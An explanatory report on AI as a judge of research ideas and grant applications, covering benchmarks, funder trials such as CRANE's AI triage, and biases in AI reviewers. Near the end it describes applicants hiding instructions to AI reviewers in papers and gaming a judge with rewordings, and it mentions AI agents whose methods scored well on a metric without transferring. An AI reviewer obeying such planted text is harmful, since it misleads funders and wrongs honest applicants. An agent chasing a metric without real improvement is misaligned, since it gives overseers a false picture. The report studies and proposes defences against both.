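AI companies can run a similar test on their own researchers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one based on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which Anthropic researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea.

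Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, and it acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, so these figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both win rates held for the same model in ordinary work, researchers would have to choose badly more than two thirds of the time for the model to win more than half the time.

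Nobody carried out the models' suggestions either, so the judging model had to estimate how well they would have worked. Still, this setup is probably closer to how a laboratory would use such a model. Researchers could ask it for a second opinion when a project seems stuck, which is when its advice is most likely to be better than their own judgment.

### Predicting citations and popular topics

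Citation counts offer far more data than experiments do. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The researchers trained models to read the two titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper.

The best trained model, which has 30 billion parameters, got 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 81.6% without special training, and did better than the trained model on computer science papers (87.5% to 83.5%). On papers from 2025, after the period the training pairs covered, the trained model got 83.1%.

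A model might predict citations just by recognising famous authors or fashionable topics. To check for this, Tong and colleagues tested pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 points. The model also picked the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine learning conference, and the paper that got more attention online in 86.3% of pairs in another set.

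Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned something general about what a scientific community values. Its success at predicting online attention is equally consistent with the model having learned what gets noticed. Both explanations could be true, and researchers can't use citations to distinguish between them.

Funders have to judge ideas before there are results, but an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so the model was judging finished work. *TastyBench*, an early test from late 2025, removed the results. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they had gathered citations, then had models compare short descriptions of each paper's core idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Rewording the question didn't help, and longer descriptions of the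 methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

The missing results explain only part of the contrast with the 80% scores. The TastyBench papers were all on a narrow topic and all had at least 20 citations, so they were harder to tell apart. The models were older and had no special training. With only 38 papers, modest skill would be hard to detect. TastyBench calls citation speed a flawed metric and doesn't claim that the models' taste is worse than people's. But a funder reading a proposal, much like these models, has to judge an idea without seeing results.

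*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the recent papers on each of 52 machine learning topics and asked them to predict up to five ideas that researchers would pursue in the following months. It repeated this at 12 monthly cut-offs, for a total of 624 rounds. Another model then compared the predicted ideas with the papers that came out.

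One forecast about language model safety predicted an automated search for multi-message jailbreaks using planned tactics. A later paper whose system chose from seven ready-made attacks counted as a match, but a paper whose system discovered its own strategies did not.

The best method was to have the model summarise recent work and then forecast from the summary. With GPT-4.1, at least one of the five ideas came true in 76% of rounds. With Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, it was 95%. But the Qwen2.5 models wrote vaguer forecasts. On a 12-point scale of generality, their ideas scored about 6.5 and GPT-4.1's scored 3.6. Across the whole study, the vaguest ideas were about twice as likely to have a match as the most specific ones. Li and colleagues couldn't work out how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from this vagueness, and they leave open whether any of the models can anticipate specific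 new work.

An alignment funder should be careful with predictions of citations or popularity. A topic that hundreds of researchers are about to take up probably needs a grant less than a neglected one does. A judge trained on citations or popularity would tend to favour the crowded topic, even though its predictions could be very accurate.

### Ideas that look better on paper

The experts in these studies had trouble predicting which ideas would work, and AI-written ideas seem to make this harder. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned them ideas about language processing to carry out, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas, and reviewers then scored the finished projects on the same qualities.

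*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Quality | Change for AI-written ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | -1.05 | -0.01 |
| Excitement | -1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | -1.88 | -0.05 |
| Overall | -1.98 | -0.63 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers rated the AI-written ones more effective than the human ones, with average scores of 6.00 and 4.83. After execution, the AI-written ideas scored lower, at 4.13 to 4.78, though that difference was small enough to be chance. The reviewers had predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly but overestimated that of the AI-written ones by nearly two points.

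Part of the reason may be that reviewers have to guess an idea's results until somebody runs the experiments. When a proposal is fluent, they can overlook a missing step that becomes obvious once somebody tries to do the work. The language model was a 2024 system, so newer models may write ideas that hold up better when tested.

This is a problem for any measure based on expert opinions of AI-written proposals, including TASTE. Its reviewers compared AI-written drafts with each other, which removes the unfair advantage over human ideas, but they could still have preferred drafts that only looked effective. An AI judge trained on past review scores would also learn to score well-written ideas too generously, and would do so for a growing number of AI-written applications.

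### Whether the skill carries over to alignment research

Some alignment research looks a lot like the tasks in these tests. Anthropic gave Claude-based agents the performance-gap problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

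The results from outcome prediction and TasteVal are directly relevant to projects like that one. Hard-to-verify research, such as the honesty experiment, is a harder case, because a model that is good at choosing experiments with a measurable result may not be good at choosing this kind.

Skill at predicting which research ideas will work may carry over to alignment, because much of the skill is the same. An experiment on honesty still needs a fair comparison, enough data and a plan for what to do if the first attempt fails. Judgment also seems to transfer between fields to some extent. When Tong and colleagues trained their larger model only on computer science papers, it got better at predicting citations in mathematics and physics too, and its overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 76.4%. But success was still measured by citations in every field. The result shows that a model can apply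 a known standard to unfamiliar topics, but alignment researchers often lack an agreed standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing the question directly. In four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the data normally used to check progress, so the models knew only roughly what they were aiming for. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring visible, so the lower multipliers understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

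When the models had no score, both built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its own training data, and the resulting scores were often a poor guide. This suggests that newer models are better at inventing a substitute measure, which is a large part of hard-to-verify research. However, Jaffe and Sherburn could check the substitute against a true score in this experiment, which isn't possible in the honesty experiment because it has no such score.

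The main evidence against transfer is that the same models can do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE.

| Model | TasteVal multiplier (best expert = 1) | TASTE accuracy (researchers = 77%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 1.12 (four tasks) | 51% |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | 1.68 (Fable 5.1, seven tasks) | 60% (Fable 5) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | not tested |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 roughly matched the best human attempts at choosing experiments, but were close to chance at predicting which safety proposal researchers preferred. This suggests that research taste may not be a single skill that carries over easily from one task to another.

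Results on TasteVal and TASTE are hard to compare directly because the tests differ in almost every way. In TasteVal, the model works on a fixed problem and learns from dozens of results, while in TASTE it gives one verdict on a short text. A model could be excellent at adjusting to results but poor at predicting them. Both tests also have wide margins of error. Opus 5.5, which did best on TasteVal, was released after TASTE, so nobody knows yet whether it would also do better on TASTE.

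A stronger reason for doubt is that GPT-4.1 became good at predicting winners only after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas where they knew which had won, and a developer can't collect 6,000 honesty experiments with known outcomes. The developer could train a model on experts' opinions instead, but the model would then learn what experts like, and the language-processing experts in the same study predicted winners no better than chance. Baig and colleagues are also uncertain how well taste in measurable research will generalise to research that is hard to verify.

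Anthropic's agents found methods for learning from a weaker model's answers that scored extremely well on the metric they were given, but the methods didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. In hard-to-verify research, noticing that kind of failure is often the main task. TasteVal found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was real, which is therefore more worrying for alignment than for ordinary engineering.

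Researchers could help settle the matter fairly cheaply by testing a judge trained on measurable outcomes, such as the one from Mule and colleagues, on TASTE's pairs before and after that training. If training on benchmark results improved its agreement with safety researchers, that would be evidence of transfer, though detecting a small gain would take far more than 92 pairs. Until then, a funder has better grounds for trusting an AI judge to predict whether a proposed method will raise a score than to decide whether that improvement would be worthwhile.

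## What happened when funders let AI score applications

Reviewers of a grant application have to judge whether the method will work, whether the result would be worth having, and whether the team can deliver it for the money. Several funders have now tried AI on real applications, some as an experiment and others to decide which applications to reject.

Many funders are short of reviewers. Applications to 12 funders rose by 57% after the launch of ChatGPT, according to *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, a post by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a private estimate that academics turn down nine in ten of UKRI's review requests.

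### Small models and partial applications

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It covers 2,267 British applications from four open calls in 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications on a secure system with no internet access, so the study could use only models that run offline. The best of the six models tested was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

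The models also read only the sections of each application on the project's vision and approach. Human reviewers had the whole application, including the sections on the team, costs, ethics and data.

Gemma scored each application ten times, using two sets of instructions with five wordings each, and the application's final score was the average. These scores were higher than the reviewers' and much closer together. In one engineering call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a pass mark of 4 would let through about two thirds of applications on the reviewers' scores and 99% on Gemma's. A funder could therefore use Gemma's scores to rank applications, but not to apply a fixed standard.

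The table shows the average rank correlations across the four calls.

| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer score | 0.26 | |
| Individual reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average panellist score | 0.17 | |
| Individual panellists | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The fair comparison is between the model's 0.19 and the reviewers' 0.24, which makes the model slightly worse than one more human reviewer. The 0.26 at the top isn't comparable with the reviewers' 0.24, because an average of several reviewers is easier to predict than a single reviewer.

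The model's scores were much less close to those of the panellists, who scored the applications that passed the first round of review. In one social science call, its average correlation with individual panellists was 0.08. Part of the gap may arise because panellists saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would make them agree with each other more. The model had no access to those comments.

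Thelwall and colleagues also converted the results into something close to pairwise accuracy. Given two applications, Gemma would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call. Fable 5 did about as well on TASTE, although TASTE kept only clear preferences and these pairs include near ties.

A stronger model with the full application might do much better. The smallest version of Gemma did much worse than the largest, so size seems to help. But the two models that reason before answering did worse than Gemma 3 27B, and stronger models did not reliably do better on TASTE. Funders also have to keep applications confidential, so they may have to use models like these unless they are willing to send applicants' unpublished ideas to an AI company.

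### Tests in Sweden, India and the United States

Sandström and Thelwall ran a similar test on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, which anyone can request under Swedish law. They scanned the printouts, translated the Swedish ones into English and told the models to judge them by the standards of 1994. Gemma 3 27B got the best result when it read only titles and summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' average scores, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers. When it read the full text, the correlation was 0.24, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be chance.

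The models' scores correlated more with each other (0.34 on average) than with the experts' scores (0.22). A funder that averaged several models' scores would therefore get steadier results, but some of the agreement between models probably comes from tendencies that the experts don't share.

The experts' scores were also a flawed standard. In a 1997 study of the same competition, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, so a model that matched those scores perfectly would have been unfair to women too.

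Some results have been much better. Ding and colleagues (2025) tested AI on proposals to use equipment at a physics facility. According to Thelwall and colleagues, its correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. Proposals to use the same equipment may be easier to compare than proposals from across a whole field.

Nagarajappa and colleagues' (2026) study of a national funding programme in India is less informative. The consultancy Technopolis Group cites it as evidence that automated screening can exclude promising proposals before an expert sees them. But according to Thelwall and colleagues, the study doesn't name its model or explain its methods in detail, so other funders can't tell whether their own systems would make the same mistakes.

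Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, has tried a more elaborate system. Each year it receives over 70 letters of interest, and generalist reviewers cut them to about 15 before subject experts get involved. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a set of AI agents that research each proposal's background and write analyses of it. Another agent then compares proposals two at a time. The system turns more than a thousand of these comparisons into a ranking, using the method that ranks chess players.

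The funder first tested the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. The AI was about as good as the generalist reviewers at picking the projects that eventually won funding. The reviewers had a built-in advantage, because a project could win only if it had first made the human shortlist, and this makes the AI's result more impressive. But the AI may also have had an advantage, because its agents searched for background on the projects after the winners had been chosen, and the post doesn't explain how the funder stopped them from finding out who had won.

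Stanford Impact Labs then ran the system alongside its 2025–2026 funding round. Staff made their choices as usual but saw the AI reports before settling the shortlist. The reports affected decisions on borderline proposals, included points that reviewers had missed, and helped staff choose experts and interview questions for the next stage. Producing them took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first review. The funder plans to keep having people review every proposal, partly because it can't yet tell whether the AI's different choices reflect better judgment or a bias against certain fields and methods.

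### How "la Caixa" checks its AI's rejections

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to help decide which applications to reject. Its main health research programme offers grants of up to €1 million and funds about one in 15 of the hundreds of applications it receives each year. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the foundation, describe the scheme in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

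Staff first check that each application is eligible. A model trained on successful applications from earlier years then flags any new application that seems unlikely to be funded. The rest go straight to full review, where three experts normally assess each one. About 80 applicants reach the final interviews.

Two human experts quickly read each application that the model flags as weak. The foundation rejects it only if both experts agree with the model, as Sandström and Thelwall explain. If either disagrees, the application goes to full review with the others.

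Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give legal and ethical reasons for this check. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also argue that the experts must be completely free to overrule the model, since a check that always confirmed the model's output would offer no protection.

In the 2025 round, the model flagged 122 of 714 applications, or 17%, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. If the experts had confirmed every flag, the foundation would have saved 366 of 2,142 full reviews but needed 244 quick ones. Sandström and Thelwall describe the reduction in reviews as small.

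It is also hard to show that the model is good at identifying applications that will fail. About 7% of applications succeed, so a random set of 122 would contain about eight winners. The model is useful only if the 122 it flagged contain far fewer. The foundation could find out by sending some flagged applications to full review without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

Because the model learned from past winners, it might rate an excellent idea as weak if the application is in a style the foundation has never funded. The two experts can correct this if they judge the application themselves instead of simply trusting the flag.

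### How CRANE rejected half its applications

CRANE is a British network for cybersecurity research. The University of Oxford leads it with £6 million from one of UKRI's research councils, as Greenberg reports in *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. In June 2026, CRANE invited applications for short pilot projects, offering up to £50,000 per project and up to about £580,000 in total.

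The call overlapped with AI safety. Its topics included protecting AI systems from manipulation and unsafe behaviour, and avoiding automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Applicants had some warning. In the call, CRANE (2026) wrote that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In a briefing the same month, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in its evaluation "subject to institutional limitations".

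Applications closed on July 31. On September 25, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of them before anyone read them, and that academics were dismayed. The panel may still have ranked the remaining applications, as the call had promised. But applicants could reasonably have expected the promise about accountable reviewers to cover rejections too.

Ten days later, CRANE committed to reviewing all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). UKRI also faced criticism, although the network had run the call. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed, with no mention of the AI triage or the reassessment.

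An argument by Thelwall and colleagues helps explain the reaction. Under the usual British system, they argue, UKRI designs the process but leaves most of the judgment to academics, so applicants are rejected by their peers. When AI replaces the reviewers, the funder becomes responsible for the verdict. CRANE took on that responsibility for half its applicants in a single step, while "la Caixa" rejected no application without review by two experts.

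The reassessment could still show other funders what was lost by letting AI reject applications unchecked, if CRANE published how many of those applications its reviewers would have funded. The test would be fairest if the reviewers didn't know which applications the AI had rejected.

### What cutting half the applications would lose

Without those figures, we have to estimate the loss. Suppose each proposal has an AI score and the average score that experts would give it, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The funder wants to keep the proposals that experts would put in the top tenth, whose expert scores average 1.75.

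With a correlation of 0.26, the AI's scores for these proposals would average only 0.46 (0.26 × 1.75) and have a standard deviation of 0.97 (√(1 − 0.26²)). A proposal is cut if its AI score is below 0, which is 0.47 standard deviations below that average, so about 32% of them would be cut.

The table shows what share of the applications experts ranked in the top tenth a funder would lose at different levels of agreement. The last column uses the share of applications that the "la Caixa" model flagged, but assumes that nobody checks the rejections.

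| AI's correlation with expert averages | Lost when AI cuts half | Lost when AI cuts 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin flip or random cut) | 50% | 17% |
| 0.26 | 32% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 1% |

If CRANE's tool agreed with experts about as well as Gemma did, nearly a third of the experts' favourite applications would have been in the rejected half.

These figures treat Gemma's rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, but correcting for this lowers the loss only from 32% to 31%. They also assume the AI judges proposals equally well at every level of quality. If it is better at recognising terrible proposals than at ranking good ones, the loss would be smaller. If it gives low scores to unusual ideas that experts would rate highly, the loss among those ideas would be larger.

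Human screening also loses good proposals. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24 with each other, one reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others. A funder that used that one reviewer to cut half the proposals would lose about 26% of the top tenth. The AI's 32% is only slightly worse, and screening with AI costs almost nothing.

Losing a third of the favourites also harms the research less than it might seem, because the funder replaces them with proposals that scored nearly as well. If a funder had 100 proposals and money for ten, the winners' expert scores would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean without triage, 1.58 after an AI cut with a correlation of 0.26, and 1.40 after a coin flip. If expert scores have a correlation of 0.19 to 0.40 with impact, as the NIH data suggest, the AI cut would lower the winners' average impact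 by 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations. This assumes that the AI adds no information about impact beyond the experts' scores.

The funder could also use the reviews it saves to get more opinions on the remaining proposals. If each had six reviewers instead of three, the correlation between two such panels' average scores would rise from 0.49 to 0.65. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the better ranking could more than make up for the good proposals lost in the AI cut. Applicants whose proposals nobody read could still reasonably complain.

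A more severe cut would be much harder to justify. Suppose an AI judge alone had cut the Alignment Project's 800 or so applications to the shortlist of 101, from which the fund chose 60 winners. With a correlation of 0.26, it would have rejected about three quarters of the 60 proposals that experts would have ranked highest, compared with 87% for a random draw. Even with a correlation of 0.6, it would have rejected about half of them. An alignment fund with similar numbers could more safely use AI to remove the weakest fifth or so and have people choose the shortlist.

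### UKRI's trial on past decisions

UKRI is taking a more cautious approach than the network it funds. It wants to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, and in September 2026 it announced eight measures to help. One is to explore "the safe use of AI-assisted assessment", starting with a trial on past applications. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit will compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions people made.

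Most of the other measures reduce the work without AI. UKRI will limit applications to some popular calls and offer fewer, larger grants for government priorities. It will test having its own staff reject weak applications, and it will more often use distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review each other's proposals. It will also interview applicants for higher-risk awards, experiment with weighing excellence against a call's strategic aims, and give programme directors more freedom to choose assessment methods.

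Some of these alternatives have the same weakness as AI triage. When a funder limits how many applications a university can submit, the university has to decide which ones to drop. Salmon cites a 2023 UKRI-commissioned review warning that universities may use less thorough procedures and have less experience of selection. Universities could then drop good proposals before UKRI knows about them. A fair assessment of AI triage would compare it with these alternatives as well as with full expert review.

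A trial on past applications is a sensible place to start because nobody loses a grant if the AI makes a mistake. It could show whether the AI would have rejected many of the applications that won funding, and whether it tends to mark down particular fields or groups of applicants. It could also fill a gap in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, who had no access to the panels' final scores.

But UKRI will have to be careful about how it measures agreement. Suppose a call funded 15% of its applications, and the AI's verdicts matched 80% of the decisions. A system that rejected every application would do better, matching 85%.

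The trial also can't show whether the AI or the panel was right when the AI favours an application the panel rejected, because there is usually no project to assess. UKRI may be able to find a few exceptions, because some rejected ideas get money elsewhere. The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience* describes a system for tracing "phoenixes", ideas that missed out on funding at first but later thrived. If the AI had favoured the future phoenixes over other rejected applications, that would be some evidence that its scores identified promising ideas the panels missed. The comparison would still leave out ideas that nobody ever funded.

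Hindsight could make the AI look better than it is. UKRI publishes details of the projects it funds, so a recent model's training data may include some of those details, or papers from the projects.

Old applications also can't show how people will behave once a system is in use. Past applicants wrote for human readers, but future applicants may write for the AI. The original panels never saw an AI score, and reviewers who see one might follow it too readily or ignore it even when it is right. Stanford Impact Labs' experience suggests that AI reports can change decisions on borderline proposals, but a comparison with past decisions can't show whether such changes are improvements.

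Researchers in Britain are preparing to study some of these questions. GRAIT, a project of about £100,000, will build a toolkit for UKRI and simulate how different uses of AI, such as shortlisting applications or adding an AI review to the human ones, would affect rankings and reviewers' workload. A larger project, TRUST-AI-PR, will look for ways to manipulate AI reviewers and develop safeguards against them. The Open University expects it to run for 18 months from December 2026, with "la Caixa" among its partners.

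## How an AI judge goes wrong and how to notice

UKRI's trial will compare an AI's conclusions with past decisions, but an AI can match those decisions well overall and still consistently underrate one kind of applicant. A funder can look for such biases by changing one thing about a proposal and having the judge score both versions. Over many proposals, the average score should stay the same if the change has nothing to do with merit and fall if the change is a serious flaw.

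### Confident writing, length and famous names

In the text that language models learn from, good research is often written in polished prose, so an AI judge may treat polish as a sign of good research. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in confident language and once with many hedges such as "appears" and "tends to", with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately.

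| Model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

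All six models preferred the confident versions. A model can score the same text differently the second time, so some changes of verdict are random. The gap between the last two columns is therefore more informative than either alone. The gap was 18 points for Sonnet 4.6. Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, so style rarely changed their verdicts.

The models penalised hedging more than they rewarded confidence. The hedged versions had about nine times as many hedges as the original papers, and all six models scored them below the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions above the originals. The models could read the evidence, which was the same in both versions, so they had little need to treat hedging as a possible sign that the authors knew about a weakness. A judge like this would put alignment researchers who are open about their uncertainty at a disadvantage.

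Of the six models, Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident writing, but it also agreed best with human reviewers. It matched their scores slightly better than they matched each other's. A funder that chose a judge only by its agreement with experts would have picked the most biased model.

Length seems to matter less. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 AI judges compared research proposals of similar strength and chose the longer one in 51% to 62% of their clear decisions, depending on the criterion. Longer proposals may sometimes deserve to win, so it helps to compare AI judges with people. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) did this for 99,277 British journal articles. In many fields, long and complex abstracts were more strongly associated with higher scores from ChatGPT than from experts, although the study didn't test whether the style caused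 the scores.

An AI judge can also miss real problems. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) damaged six real British computer science proposals in 42 ways, for example by inflating the budget, removing a key team member or setting an impossible timetable. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, reviewed each damaged version and caught only 21% of the flaws.

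The model was best at detecting mismatches between the proposal and the funder's call, catching 41% of them. It caught only about 6% of the damage to clarity, such as vague methods, and never flagged unexplained abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues think the model infers what the applicant probably meant and carries on. That is helpful in a chatbot, but a reviewer that fills in a vague method may miss that the applicant hasn't worked it out.

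These figures come from one small model and six proposals, with no human detection rate for comparison. A leading model might do much better. Having the model review a proposal section by section raised its detection score from 17% to 29%, which is an easy improvement. To test a judge, a funder could make both kinds of edit to its own old proposals. If the judge takes off more points for hedges than for an impossible timetable, it isn't reliable enough to reject proposals.

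Bias toward famous names is easier to test for, because the funder only has to swap the names. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, the same ten papers thousands of times under invented authors, some listed at Harvard or Stanford and others at less prestigious public universities in the same states. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field, though the effect on rejections was smaller and mostly too weak to be sure of. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) also found a strong preference for highly ranked institutions.

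Other biases can point in opposite directions in different models. In AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan's *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to favour people from the Global South, while two small open models favoured the Global North. So a funder has to test the exact model it plans to use, and test again when it switches models.

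Removing names from proposals may not hide who wrote them. In the study by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts, because its training data included earlier drafts and news coverage. Alignment is a small field where people often post ideas online before applying for money, so a judge may recognise many applicants. The funder can check for this by asking the model who it thinks wrote each proposal.

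### AI-written proposals

A judge might also favour writing that resembles its own. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, about half of which had worked with AI. On a 5-point scale, GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher than the others, while a human panel scored them 0.04 points higher. The difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance (95% interval -0.10 to 0.39).

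Larger studies have mostly found other explanations for this kind of gap. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine learning conferences. At ICLR, reviews that showed signs of AI help scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, but scored the remaining papers only 0.25 points higher. This apparent favouritism disappeared once Sharma and colleagues controlled for paper quality. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

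The same mistake is easy to make when testing whether a model prefers its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each picked sets of story elements from a fixed list and then rated everyone's picks, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Kimi K2.6 rated its own picks 1.09 points higher than other models' picks on a 7-point scale, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's picks highly too. Chae and colleagues found no overall preference for a model's own picks after they allowed for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) likewise found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas for experiments.

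A funder should ask whether a judge scores its own model's proposals higher than other judges do, rather than whether it scores them above other proposals.

A judge's scores do depend on what it is told about authorship. Chae and colleagues also had the ten judges score research proposals, sometimes telling them that a proposal was their own and sometimes that it came from another model. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10, regardless of who had written the proposal, but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

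An AI judge can penalize applicants for being honest about how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 150 recent ICLR submissions, changing only the section where authors state how they used AI. Disclosing AI help with writing, coding or research feedback did not significantly change the scores from any reviewer. Stating that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered the scores from three of them, by up to 0.48 points out of 10 for Gemini 4 Argon.

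Whether half a point matters depends on how close together the scores are. When Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27% of papers, the disclosure raised Argon's rejection rate by 16 percentage points among papers it would otherwise have accepted. One reviewer, a system called Jev, gives a probability for each rating. Its rejection rate rose by 13 points when the simulation used its most likely rating, and by 77 points when it used its average rating, which has many more possible values. Funders that rank proposals by scores with decimals, as is common with AI judges, should expect small biases to change many decisions. The simplest protection is to collect the disclosure but not show it to the judge.

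Some apparent preference for AI writing is a preference for detail. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026), automatic scorers rated unusual uses for everyday objects. They preferred machine-written ideas, but once the researchers controlled for how elaborate each idea was, the scorers preferred the human ones. A preference for detail still hurts applicants competing against longer AI-written proposals, but this result suggests that a strict word limit would help them more than trying to detect AI writing.

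### Applicants who write for the judge

Applicants can exploit any predictable habit of a judge. In 2025, people discovered that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers they posted online. Leysen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such instructions can raise an AI reviewer's rating. A funder can look for hidden instructions by comparing the text the model receives with what a person sees on the page, and can send any mismatch to a staff member.

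Hidden instructions are cheating, but applicants can also tailor proposals to a judge without breaking any rule. Suppose an applicant uses the funder's model to score 20 rewordings of one proposal. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 1.87 standard deviations above their average. If rewording moves scores half as much as real differences between proposals do, submitting that version would lift an average proposal above about 82% of the field without any change to the research.

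Applicants may change the research claims too. According to *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), asking a model to anticipate criticism can change what a text claims, and an AI evaluator can prefer the changed version. So a researcher who uses a model to polish a proposal might promise something slightly different from what they meant.

Revision can improve a proposal. Chen and colleagues studied student teams that had a week to revise their proposals. The human panel's scores rose by 0.18 points out of 5, with no significant difference between teams that used AI and teams that didn't. A rise in the AI judge's scores is worrying when human reviewers' scores don't rise too. To detect this, a funder could have people score a random sample of applications in every round without seeing the AI's scores, and also use a second model that applicants don't know about for comparison. If the main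 judge's average rises from year to year while the other two averages stay flat, applicants are probably learning what raises its scores.

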